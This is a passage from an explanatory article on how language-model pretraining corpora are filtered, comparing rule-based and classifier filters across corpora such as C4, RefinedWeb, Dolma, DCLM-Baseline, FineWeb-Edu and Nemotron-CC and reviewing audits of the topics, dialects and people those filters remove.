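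The scores are still easy to mistake for probabilities of harm. With *h* at 1 per cent, a page that scores 0.5 has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, and one that scores 0.9 has a 9 per cent chance. A designer who sets the threshold at 0.9, believing that nine out of ten pages above it are harmful, could remove far more harmless text than intended.

Testing such a classifier against the crawl is misleading too. Suppose that 1 per cent of crawl pages are harmful (*h* = 0.01), and that the classifier catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless pages. It then flags 1.05 per cent of the crawl, and about 90 per cent of those flags are correct. A designer who counts every flagged crawl page as a mistake will overestimate the false-positive rate about tenfold, and may raise the threshold and let more harmful pages through. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in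 Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows how to correct such measurements if *h* is known. The designer multiplies *h* by the share of known harmful pages that the classifier catches, subtracts the result from the share of crawl pages flagged, and divides by 1 − *h*. Reading a few hundred of the flagged pages is a simpler check.

The designer can also clean the contrast set before training. In the "spy" method, which Bekker and Davis's survey describes, the designer mixes some known harmful pages, the spies, into the crawl pages and trains a first classifier with the whole mixture labelled harmless. The designer then keeps only the crawl pages that this classifier rates as less likely to be harmful than every spy. The method needs plenty of known harmful pages, because a handful of spies gives an unreliable cutoff.

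Spies don't help with kinds of harm that the designer hasn't collected, and collections of harmful text are seldom random samples. Suppose that 60 per cent of the harmful pages in a crawl are openly abusive and 40 per cent use coded language that looks like ordinary political argument. Because open abuse is easier to find, it makes up 95 per cent of the designer's collection, and coded language makes up only 5 per cent. The classifier will then underestimate the risk of coded pages by a factor of eight. It will give a coded page with a 40 per cent chance of being harmful a score of 5 per cent, the same error as with the forum pages.

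A negative filter keeps the pages it scores too low, whereas a positive filter discards them. For instance, a negative filter built from research papers to remove weapons knowledge may miss the same information written in a hobbyist's slang.

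## How major corpora combine the two kinds of filter

Few developers rely on only one kind of filter. Most run several negative filters first and any positive filter for quality last.

### The usual order

Developers usually start by rejecting blocked web addresses. They then extract the text from the remaining pages, identify its language, apply heuristic rules, remove duplicates and score the surviving documents with a quality classifier. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that follows this order but stops after deduplication. The pipeline first checks each address against a list of 4.6 million blocked domains, so it doesn't extract text from blocked pages. It identifies the language before applying the rules because many rules work in only one language. Language identification left 48 per cent of the crawled documents, and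 the rules reduced this to 23 per cent.

The main reason for this order is that rules take much less computation than classifiers. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report in *Dolma* that rules like C4's took 122 processor-hours per terabyte, so one large rented machine could process 200 terabytes in about five days. At 400 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, the FineWeb-Edu classifier would need 96,000 GPU-hours to score the 240 trillion tokens of unfiltered text that Li, Fang and colleagues collected for DataComp-LM. That is more than the 80,000 that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues used to train all their test models for FineWeb.

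A fastText classifier takes much less compute, but there is another reason to run it last. Many developers keep a fixed percentage of documents, so the number they keep depends on how many reach the classifier. Suppose the rules would remove 600 of 1,000 pages. If the classifier runs after the rules, keeping the top 10 per cent leaves 40 pages. If it runs first, it keeps 100, and all of them also pass the rules if the pages that break the rules all score badly. The same percentage is then less strict, because two and a half times as many pages remain.

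When every filter applies a fixed test to unaltered documents, the order of the filters doesn't change which documents survive, so a developer can start with the test that takes the least compute. In Dolma 3, the latest pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, language identification comes after most of the rule-based filters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

The timing of deduplication is less predictable. Soldaini and colleagues removed documents with repeated URLs or identical text before applying the rules, which left far fewer documents to process. They removed repeated paragraphs last, because cutting paragraphs out of a page could disrupt the content filters.

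Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues found that deduplication can make a corpus worse. They first removed near-copies across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, starting with the newest and working backwards. This left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them were barely better than models trained on text with all its duplicates. The method had removed about 90 per cent of one 2013 snapshot, and a model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the rest, which contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, while spam disappears. When the researchers deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got better models.

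They then compared the badly deduplicated 2013 text, as an example of poor text, with the separately deduplicated version, as an example of good text, on more than 50 statistics. This gave them 16 candidate rules, and they kept the three that helped most in training. One removes a document if no more than 12 per cent of its lines end with punctuation. It removed about 10 per cent of tokens, whereas C4's rule of cutting every line without final punctuation removed about 30 per cent. Together the three rules removed 22 per cent of tokens and raised the average test score by about one percentage point.

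Text extraction can matter as much as filtering. Li, Fang and colleagues applied the same rules to text from three extractors and trained a model on each result. The model trained on Common Crawl's ready-made text had a CORE score of 20.7, and the models trained on text from two stricter extractors scored 24.1 and 24.5. The team's best quality classifier added 2.7 points at the same model size.

### One crawl sample, stage by stage

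In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto applied DataComp-LM's published filters to a random sample of about 670 million tokens from that project's pool. The English filter alone kept 28.2 per cent of the tokens. All the RefinedWeb-style rules, including the English filter, kept 13 per cent. The full pipeline, which adds deduplication and the fastText classifier, kept 2.1 per cent.

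Out of every 1,000 tokens, the language filter removes 718, the other rules remove 152, and the last stage removes 109, leaving 21. The last stage removes the fewest tokens but the largest share of what reaches it. It keeps only 16 per cent, while the other rules keep 46 per cent of the English text.

The one-in-six figure isn't the classifier's own retention rate, because the last stage also includes deduplication. It is also a share of tokens, while DataComp-LM's classifier keeps the top 10 per cent of documents. If the classifier kept a tenth of the documents in this sample too, the documents that survived the last stage must have been, on average, at least 1.6 times as long as those that entered it.

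The full DataComp-LM corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6 per cent of the pool. The sample's share is slightly higher, perhaps partly because a sample that small contains few copies of the same page for deduplication to remove.

The filters also overlap. Applied alone, a repetition rule kept 45.3 per cent of the sample and the stop-word rule kept 50.4 per cent. If those two and the English filter removed text independently, only 6.4 per cent would survive all three, but 13 per cent survived these and several other filters. Much of the overlap probably comes from non-English pages. A page in Chinese, for example, fails both the English filter and a test for English stop words.

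### The case against quality classifiers

Developers disagreed about positive filters from the start. GPT-3 and the Pile used quality classifiers on their crawled text, while C4 and MassiveText, the corpus behind Gopher, relied on rules. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues also chose rules. They used machine learning only to identify languages, to avoid adding undesirable biases to the model, and called this approach "neutral filtering". They filtered adult content by web address alone, because word lists like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages.

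RefinedWeb's developers wanted 3 to 6 trillion tokens, enough for models of up to 200 billion parameters, and ended up with about 5 trillion. They removed Wikipedia and arXiv from the crawl so that other developers could add clean copies later. Even so, their models, trained only on RefinedWeb, did better than models trained on the Pile, which combines web pages with books, papers and other selected sources. The result showed that a web corpus could be good without a quality classifier or trusted sources.

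The argument about bias is weaker than the result. One of the two studies that Penedo, Malartic and colleagues cite to support the argument examined C4, whose obscenity filter is a word list, so that study is evidence against a rule rather than a trained filter. Their own language identification step is a trained positive filter, and it removed more of the crawl than any other step. "Neutral" here means that the developers chose no reference set for quality, which avoids one source of bias but leaves the others.

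Soldaini and colleagues took the same position for the first version of Dolma, citing the Gopher and Falcon teams. They also objected to the term "quality filter" because they consider the criteria such filters use to select text inherently ideological. Their filter combined Gopher's rules with C4's punctuation rule. In tests with 1.2-billion-parameter models, this combination performed best, and the punctuation rule alone performed better than either the full set of C4 rules or the Gopher rules.

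Soldaini and colleagues used toxicity classifiers as negative filters on individual sentences. At a threshold of 0.4, these removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the text. At 0.0004 they removed 29 to 35 per cent, and the resulting models were generally better. A threshold that low removes any sentence that even slightly resembles a toxic comment, so the negative filter works more like a positive one, keeping only text that looks clearly inoffensive. Soldaini and colleagues still chose 0.4 because they needed the tokens. Their rules, toxicity filters and deduplication removed mostly different text, so the total loss grew faster than they had expected.

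One of their measurements suggested that a quality classifier would add something to the rules. They had started from the output of CCNet, which sorts pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, and about 22 per cent of the text was in the most similar group both before and after they applied the rules. The rules were therefore removing text that resembled Wikipedia at about the same rate as other text. A positive filter would select for a property that the rules didn't, though the measurement couldn't show whether selecting for it was useful.

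### How classifiers became standard

In 2024, Li, Fang and colleagues compared four existing corpora by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on them with a fixed recipe. RefinedWeb had the highest CORE score (36.9), ahead of RedPajama (35.3), Dolma (35.0) and C4 (34.2). They therefore built DCLM-Baseline by adopting RefinedWeb's rules and adding their own fastText classifier as the final step.

The classifier was made central to DCLM-Baseline because of its effect on test scores. A model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens mostly from DCLM-Baseline, scored 64 per cent on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing to train, scored 66 per cent.

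A second experiment suggests that adding trusted sources may not improve a corpus already selected by a strict positive filter like this classifier, at least on these tests. The researchers replaced a third of each corpus with Wikipedia, books, papers, code and Stack Exchange answers. CORE rose by 2.2 points for C4 and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 for DCLM-Baseline.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu for a similar reason. The developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used classifiers trained on language-model ratings, but nobody had publicly tested the method on a large web corpus. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 33.6 per cent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. One trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score.

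Some researchers who had declined to use quality classifiers later adopted them. Guilherme Penedo is the first author of both the RefinedWeb and FineWeb papers. FineWeb still relies on rules, and the classifier-filtered FineWeb-Edu is a separate release, so users can choose between them. The change was clearer at the Allen Institute for AI. Soldaini and several others worked on both Dolma and DataComp-LM, and Dolma 3 scores every web page with a fastText classifier. The classifier's reference set contains OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5, as DataComp-LM's did, along with two collections of chatbot conversations.

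These experiments settled whether classifiers improve benchmark scores, but they didn't resolve the objection about bias. Li, Fang and colleagues include some analysis of fairness but leave most of the subject to future work. Developers could measure a classifier's benefit in a single training run, while nobody had an equally simple way to measure its bias.

### Quality tiers

The next objection was that strict filters leave too little text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), who built Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus, point out that the DataComp-LM and FineWeb-Edu filters remove around 90 per cent of the text. About 80 per cent of what remains is near-duplicates, so DataComp-LM contains only about 1 trillion distinct tokens and FineWeb-Edu about 0.2 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. A developer could train on the smaller corpora repeatedly, but repetition helps much less after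 about four passes.

Su and colleagues sorted the text into quality levels instead of discarding most of it. They scored every document with three classifiers. One was DataComp-LM's, and the other two judged educational value and were trained on ratings from different language models. They ranked the documents by each classifier's scores and divided each ranking into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 to 19. A document's final number is the highest of its three, so it reaches the top group if any one classifier puts it in the top 5 per cent.

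They then tested each group by continuing the training of a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a third of them from that group. They used the results to merge the 20 groups into five levels, so a document's level depends on both its scores and how much its group helped the model. The top level holds 12.6 per cent of the tokens and the bottom level 9.2 per cent.

Combining classifiers matters because they often disagree. In one crawl snapshot, Su and colleagues found that only 10 per cent of the documents rated as high quality by either the FineWeb-Edu classifier or DataComp-LM's were rated so by both. Each filter improves test scores but discards most of what the other selects, so a designer who uses only one probably removes many good documents by mistake.

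*Nemotron-CC* also changes the usual order. Su and colleagues found that the conventional rules, together with a perplexity filter, removed 18 per cent of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, so they ran the classifiers first and applied the rules only to low-scoring text. In one experiment, this raised the MMLU score from 54.1 to 57.5 per cent compared with applying the rules to all text, but lowered the average of the other benchmarks from 60.9 to 60.6. In CuraWeb, Li, Zhou and colleagues later took a similar approach, exempting science, mathematics and code from their rules. Both methods need more computation than the usual order because they run a classifier on far more text.

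The full Nemotron-CC corpus has 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of original text. Models trained on 1 trillion tokens, mostly from either Nemotron-CC or DCLM-Baseline, had nearly equal MMLU scores (53.0 and 53.4 per cent). Nemotron-CC is larger, so it should be more useful in longer runs. Su and colleagues trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, about half of them from Nemotron-CC, and it scored 70.3 per cent on MMLU, compared with 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its average over ten tests was only half a point higher than Llama's, and nearly all of that difference came from MMLU.

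In Dolma 3, a document's quality tier determines how many times it appears. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, cutting 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion, so that any repetition in the final corpus would be deliberate. They sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and divided each topic into 20 quality tiers. Documents in higher tiers appear more often, up to seven times. In one of their examples, they leave out the bottom 40 per cent of a topic and include the top 5 per cent seven times.

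They found that repeating the best documents worked better than a cutoff when they had more text than they needed. An ordinary filter selecting 250 billion tokens from a trillion would take one copy of the top quarter. A developer could instead take three copies of the top 5 per cent and one copy of the next 10 per cent, which also makes 250 billion tokens. The second selection is stricter because it uses only 15 per cent of the documents.

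Ranking pages within each topic also reduces one bias of a positive filter. A cooking page competes only with other cooking pages, so a classifier that gives low scores to the whole subject can't remove it. But Ettinger and colleagues didn't separate pages by format, so a forum thread about cooking still competes with encyclopedic articles about cooking. They chose the share of each topic by training many small models on different mixtures and predicting which mixture would do best on their tests. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software, so the tests influenced the corpus even before the quality classifier did.

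Developers can also make a filter stricter during training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models from Swiss universities, describes using the highest-scoring third of the text in 20 languages for the first 12 trillion tokens, then switching to the top tenth. Li, Fang and colleagues likewise used a stricter fastText threshold at the end of their longest run. The looser filter gives the model more varied text earlier in training.

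### Rewriting low-scoring pages

Filters that discard low-scoring pages lose some useful information that is badly written. Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter language model to rewrite the pages in their lowest-scoring level in the style of Wikipedia, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. Replacing the originals with the rewritten pages raised the average test score from 52.5 to 54.0, although the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1.

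They also rewrote the best pages, in this case to avoid repeating the same text many times. The model turned these pages into summaries, lists of facts, and questions with answers, producing about 1.5 trillion tokens from 451 billion. In a mixture that repeated the best documents eight times, replacing four of the repeats with rewritten versions raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7.

The gains are modest. Su and colleagues didn't check whether the rewritten text was accurate, and they suggest that invented or distorted facts might explain the lower scores on some tests. Rewriting also makes quality scores harder to interpret. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that a Wikipedia-like style can raise a page's score without adding any information, so a developer who rewrites pages and then filters them again may be selecting for the rewriter's style.

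### Languages with little trusted text

Most of these methods were designed for English. Developers have to adapt rules to each new language, and quality classifiers are even harder to transfer because they need a reference set that many languages don't have.

The *Apertus* corpus covers 1,811 languages. For 20 languages with plenty of text, its developers used FineWeb2-HQ, a positively filtered version of the multilingual corpus FineWeb2 that keeps only the best third of their text. For the rest, they used FineWeb2 with no further filter for quality or toxicity. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a search index of the Apertus training text, specifies that they took a random 33 per cent sample of these other languages. The sampling preserves the balance between languages. Without it, the weight of the smaller languages relative to the 20 large ones would have tripled.

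The same developers filtered toxic text in nine languages, removing the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each. This avoids comparing scores between classifiers, but it removes the same share of documents from every language, regardless of how much abuse appears online in that language.

*Apertus* also applies a negative filter based on permission. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, but many added restrictions on AI crawlers only after Common Crawl had copied their pages. The developers collected the largest sites' robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed the pages those files blocked, even from crawls dating back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the tokens in other languages. They kept pages from sites with no available file, which is the default in any negative filter.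 *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the family's newer models still follow this policy.

One way to filter smaller languages for quality is to borrow examples from larger ones. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* tests this with embeddings from a network trained on about 100 languages, which places similar meanings close together whatever the language. A classifier trained on these embeddings in one language can score text in another. The researchers trained models of 1 billion parameters on text chosen by a classifier for one language or by a classifier trained on many:

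| Language of the text | No quality filter | Classifier for that language | Classifier for many languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 40.2% | 41.9% | 42.4% |
| Spanish | 36.4% | 37.5% | 38.6% |

The pooled classifier did best in both languages, but it also had a larger reference set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding languages. More surprisingly, a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, with a correlation of 0.88. The language model trained on its selection scored higher on average than the one trained on the French classifier's selection.

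The researchers acknowledge that the Nordic classifier may have learned to detect the layout of instructions and answers, which looks much the same in every language. The reference set for the French classifier, which comes from FineWeb2-HQ, includes questions from a multilingual MMLU and from a test called INCLUDE, and the evaluation uses versions of both. Part of the improvement in scores may therefore come from choosing pages that resemble the tests, although Spanish scores also rose on HellaSwag, which isn't in the reference set.

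Strict filters can also leave too little training text in smaller languages. When the researchers kept only the top 10 per cent of Arabic text, they had to repeat it ten times to have enough for training. The same percentage of English text would still leave trillions of tokens.

### The corpora compared

The next table leaves out language identification and deduplication, which nearly all these corpora use. If developers report a corpus's size instead of the share of the crawl it kept, the table gives the size. A dash marks a missing figure.

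| Corpus | Year | Negative filters | Positive filter for quality | Amount kept | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | Line and page rules, obscenity list | None | About 175 billion tokens | Keep natural English prose |
| GPT-3's crawled text | 2020 | None described | Classifier with random sampling | About 1% of compressed text | Bring the crawl closer to trusted text |
| The Pile's crawled text | 2020 | Boilerplate removal | Classifier for likeness to WebText | About 60 billion tokens | Remove pages unlike WebText |
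| MassiveText (web part) | 2021 | SafeSearch, Gopher's rules | None | — | Model scores can favour repetitive text and are costly |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Blocked addresses, Gopher's rules, line rules | None | Just over 10% of the crawl | Avoid adding bias; keep trillions of tokens |
| Dolma | 2024 | Gopher's rules, one C4 rule, toxicity classifiers | None | About 6% of bytes, all sources | Earlier arguments against quality classifiers |
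| FineWeb | 2024 | Blocked addresses, Gopher's rules, most C4 rules, three new rules | None | 42% of tokens left by the first rules | Each step raised test scores |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | Same as FineWeb | Educational classifier | 9% of FineWeb's tokens | Better knowledge and reasoning scores |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | RefinedWeb's rules | fastText classifier, top 10% | 1.6% of crawled tokens | Best result in controlled tests |
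| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | Rules for low-scoring text only | Three classifiers, five levels | 4.4 trillion original tokens, 13% of them in the top level | Enough distinct text for long training runs |
| FineWeb2-HQ | 2025 | FineWeb2's rules, toxicity filter | Classifiers for 20 languages | 10% or 33% of FineWeb2 text in the versions Apertus used | Select structured, knowledge-rich text |
| Apertus | 2025 | Owners' opt-outs, most toxic 5% in nine languages | FineWeb2-HQ, FineWeb-Edu and similar sets | 92% of English and 96% of other tokens after opt-outs | Respect consent and limit legal risk |
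| Dolma 3 (web part) | 2025 | Blocked addresses, rules | fastText classifier, 20 tiers per topic | 3.8% of documents before quality selection | Repeat only the best text |
| CuraWeb | 2026 | Blocked addresses, loosened rules | Quality model | 56% of documents, from address check to quality model | Stop rules from removing science and code |
| GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude | 2023 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

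The percentages have different starting points, so they don't rank the corpora by strictness, and a designer who wants to copy one needs to know what text had already been removed. FineWeb-Edu kept 9 per cent and DCLM-Baseline 1.6 per cent, but FineWeb-Edu's figure is a share of text that had already passed FineWeb's rules and deduplication. FineWeb-Edu is 3.6 per cent of the 36 trillion tokens that FineWeb's first rules left, and the share would be lower still if the text those rules removed were counted. RefinedWeb's figure switches from documents to tokens partway through the calculation.

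The last row reflects a 2024 finding by Soldaini and colleagues that the developers of these models had published little or nothing about their training text, not even its size or sources. Companies that let people download their models, such as Meta and Mistral, often withheld the data too. In October 2026, Xu and colleagues wrote that even the strongest downloadable models still typically come without their data or the code used to prepare it. OpenAI published the exact sampling formula for GPT-3's filter in 2020 but gave no comparable account for GPT-4. Nobody outside these companies can therefore say whether their filters resemble the ones in the table.

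## Checking what a filter has discarded

A retention rate measures how much text a corpus lost, but finding out what kind of text requires examining the discarded documents. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most recent developers publish neither their filtering code nor its results. A filter's designer may therefore be the only person who can check what it discarded, and only if that text still exists.

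An audit has five steps:

1. Keep the discarded text, or a random sample of it, with each document's score and the rule that removed it. Keep a sample of the surviving text too, because a removal rate depends on both.
2. Draw a separate random sample from the removals of each filter in the pipeline.
3. Group the documents by topic and format and, where possible, by region, dialect or the people they mention.
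4. Calculate each group's removal rate, as a share of the documents that reached the filter.
5. Read some removed documents from each group and count how many the filter should have kept.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) provides classifiers that group English web pages into 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. Auditors often use clustering instead, which groups similar documents without predefined categories. When Wettig and colleagues tried clustering, the clusters followed topic much more closely than format, so an audit based on clusters could miss a filter that removes forum threads on every subject.

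A reviewer can start by reading 50 documents from a group, which is enough to estimate the share of mistakes to within about 14 percentage points at worst. Reading 400 reduces that worst-case margin to about 5 points.

### What C4's word list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues compared the versions of C4 made with and without its obscenity list.

The list removed 7.6 per cent of the documents, reducing the corpus from 395 million to 365 million. It removed 21 per cent of the tokens, reducing them from 198 billion to 156 billion, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 427. Longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, scattered at random, the list would remove 4 per cent of 400-word pages and 33 per cent of 4,000-word pages. Vinagre and colleagues acknowledge a similar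 weakness in their Portuguese rules, which discard a mostly good document because of a small bad part. Filtering by sentence or paragraph could keep the good parts but would complicate the pipeline.

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to find out what they were about. Only 16 clusters, holding 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. Not all of the remaining 69 per cent were removed by mistake, since some clusters consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to remove.

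The researchers also searched for words describing gender, sexuality, race and religion. Words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were most strongly associated with removal. In a hand check of 50 documents, 22 per cent of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those that mentioned "gay" were not offensive or sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the removed pages in the check were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but a large minority weren't. The sample is so small that, even if the researchers read 50 pages for each word, the true figure for "gay" could be from about 24 to 50 per cent.

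### Removal rates by dialect

Dodge and colleagues then used a statistical model to label each document by dialect. The list removed 42 per cent of the documents labelled African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those labelled White-aligned English.

Reading removed pages at random would probably not have revealed this gap. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same model and found 447,032 documents labelled African American English without the list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37 per cent. Those 166,000 documents are about one in 180 of everything the list removed, so a random sample of 100 removed pages would more likely than not contain none of them.

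The labels are rough. The model, from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), learned which words are typical of four demographic groups from tweets with known locations and US census data on the racial make-up of each author's area. Nobody labelled the tweets by dialect. The paper calls the link between race and African American English "complicated and imperfect" even for individual authors, and census figures for an area are a rougher guide. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), which uses the same model, notes that a tweet can score highly because of the demographics attached to its author as well as its wording. A web page normally lacks this demographic information, so its label presumably depends on vocabulary alone.

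Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with some training in linguistics, to judge documents that the model had labelled as being in that dialect. The model was least reliable when it assigned the highest probabilities. The judges found features of the dialect in only 23 per cent of documents given a probability above 0.9, compared with 45 per cent of those given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

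The 42 per cent is therefore the removal rate for pages with a certain vocabulary, many of which may be spam, rather than the share of African American writing that the list removed. The direction of the bias has better support. Deas and colleagues also used a separate detector for 17 grammatical features, such as the "be" in "He be driving". Among documents that the first model scored as at least 30 per cent likely to be African American English, every feature was rarer in the version of C4 made with the list.

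### GPT-3's filter and school newspapers

Auditing a positive filter is harder when its developer has published neither the filter nor the discarded pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from OpenAI's description, replacing WebText with an open imitation. To test it on text of known origin, they scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census and education statistics.

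Regressions estimated how each characteristic of a school or its area affected the average score of the school's articles when the other characteristics stayed the same. The main regression covered 968 schools. The table restates some of its results in percentage points, where 1 point is 0.01 on the classifier's 0-to-1 scale.

| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
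| In a wholly urban county, not a wholly rural one | +6.9 points |
| 20 points more adults with a degree | +1.2 points |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 points |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public, not private | +1.5 points |

Each effect except the first is small, but they add up. A school in a wholly urban county would score about 12 points more than a rural school if home values there were four times as high, the share of graduates was 40 points higher and there were four times as many students. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, raising an article's score from 0.30 to 0.42 doubles its chance of being kept, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent.

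The characteristics explain only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, and the regression doesn't include the articles' topics. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Some of the gap between urban and rural schools may exist because their students write about different things. The study can show that the filter favours articles from some places, but not that it penalises the way people write in others.

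Gururangan and colleagues also compared the classifier's scores with other measures of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar scores. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the mark did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction, and even lower than amateur fan fiction.

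### What different reference sets leave out

School newspapers are a narrow genre, but *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page describing their owner. The study used these pages to identify each site's topic and its owner's occupation and country, then ran ten filters on another page from the same site.

Four of the filters were classifiers like GPT-3's. They shared the same contrast set, so any difference between them must come from the reference set. For each classifier, the table gives the topic with the largest share of its pages kept when only the top-scoring 10 per cent of all pages were kept, and the topic with the largest share removed when only the bottom 10 per cent were removed. A filter unaffected by topic would keep or remove 10 per cent of each.

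| Reference set | Best topic | Kept | Worst topic | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Research and universities | 26% | Cleaning services | 22% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media | 32% | Property sales | 20% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media | 28% | Blogs | 21% |
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit links | News and media | 27% | Homes | 21% |

Occupations followed the same pattern. The classifier trained on Reddit links kept 43 per cent of game developers' pages in the strict test and removed 31 per cent of home inspectors' pages in the lenient one. Lucy and colleagues also found that the trained quality filters tended slightly to favour more prestigious occupations. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals over organisations, even among pages on the same topic, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors.

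Gopher's heuristic rules also affected topics very unevenly, removing 47 per cent of pages from women's fashion sites but 19 per cent from legal ones. Pages in the commonly removed topics often consisted of product names and specifications, and the original pages had probably relied on pictures.

Region mattered most for language identification. One language identifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Eastern Asian sites were often about industrial equipment, a topic that scored badly, but all four identifiers still gave Asian sites the lowest scores after the researchers allowed for topic. Some of these pages were in more than one language, and others were entirely in English but contained names that the identifiers didn't recognise as English.

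The study covers only sites with an "about" page whose text already looked more likely than not to be English, so it probably understates the losses from language identification. It also tests each filter alone, while a real pipeline applies several in succession. These limits don't affect its main result, that changing the reference set changes which subjects count as high quality.

### Harm filters and the people they remove

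Stranisci and Hardmeier tested how filters affect mentions of people. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot and matched the names in these documents to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and from certain minorities in Western countries. The table gives the share of mentions each filter removed.

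| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the quality classifiers did the reverse. Stranisci and Hardmeier give less weight to the losses among men because the quality classifiers aren't designed to detect harm. But a filter's purpose doesn't matter when measuring whose mentions a corpus loses. A group can lose far more text to a filter that favors it relative to another group than to one that disfavors it. The classifier trained on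 Reddit links removed nearly eight times as many mentions of Western women as C4's word list did.

Some of the difference reflects what the harm filters are meant to do. Among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. The study counts only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, and it covers the people a text mentions rather than the person who wrote it.

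For a follow-up audit in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students what harm might come from keeping each of 500 sentences and what harm might come from removing it. The students would have kept 88.5 per cent of the sentences that harm filters had flagged, most often because a sentence contained practical information or a political viewpoint. This figure almost certainly overstates the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. Asking about both kinds of harm is still a good way to review text in any audit, because it makes reviewers consider what the corpus would lose.

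In the same study, C4's list flagged 77 per cent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. The study counted only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so these aren't removal rates for the crawl. To compare removal rates, an auditor also needs the sentences that no filter flagged.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

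Comparisons between groups can't easily separate style from subject matter, since different people write about different things. An auditor can instead change one property of a document and score it again. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed how much a score can depend on presentation by rewriting 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia. This raised the pages' mean FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from two similar classifiers rose by slightly more than 0.4.

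The researchers repeated the test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area. A clearer page may be easier to learn from, which could justify part of the increase. The language model may also have changed some of the information when rewriting the pages.

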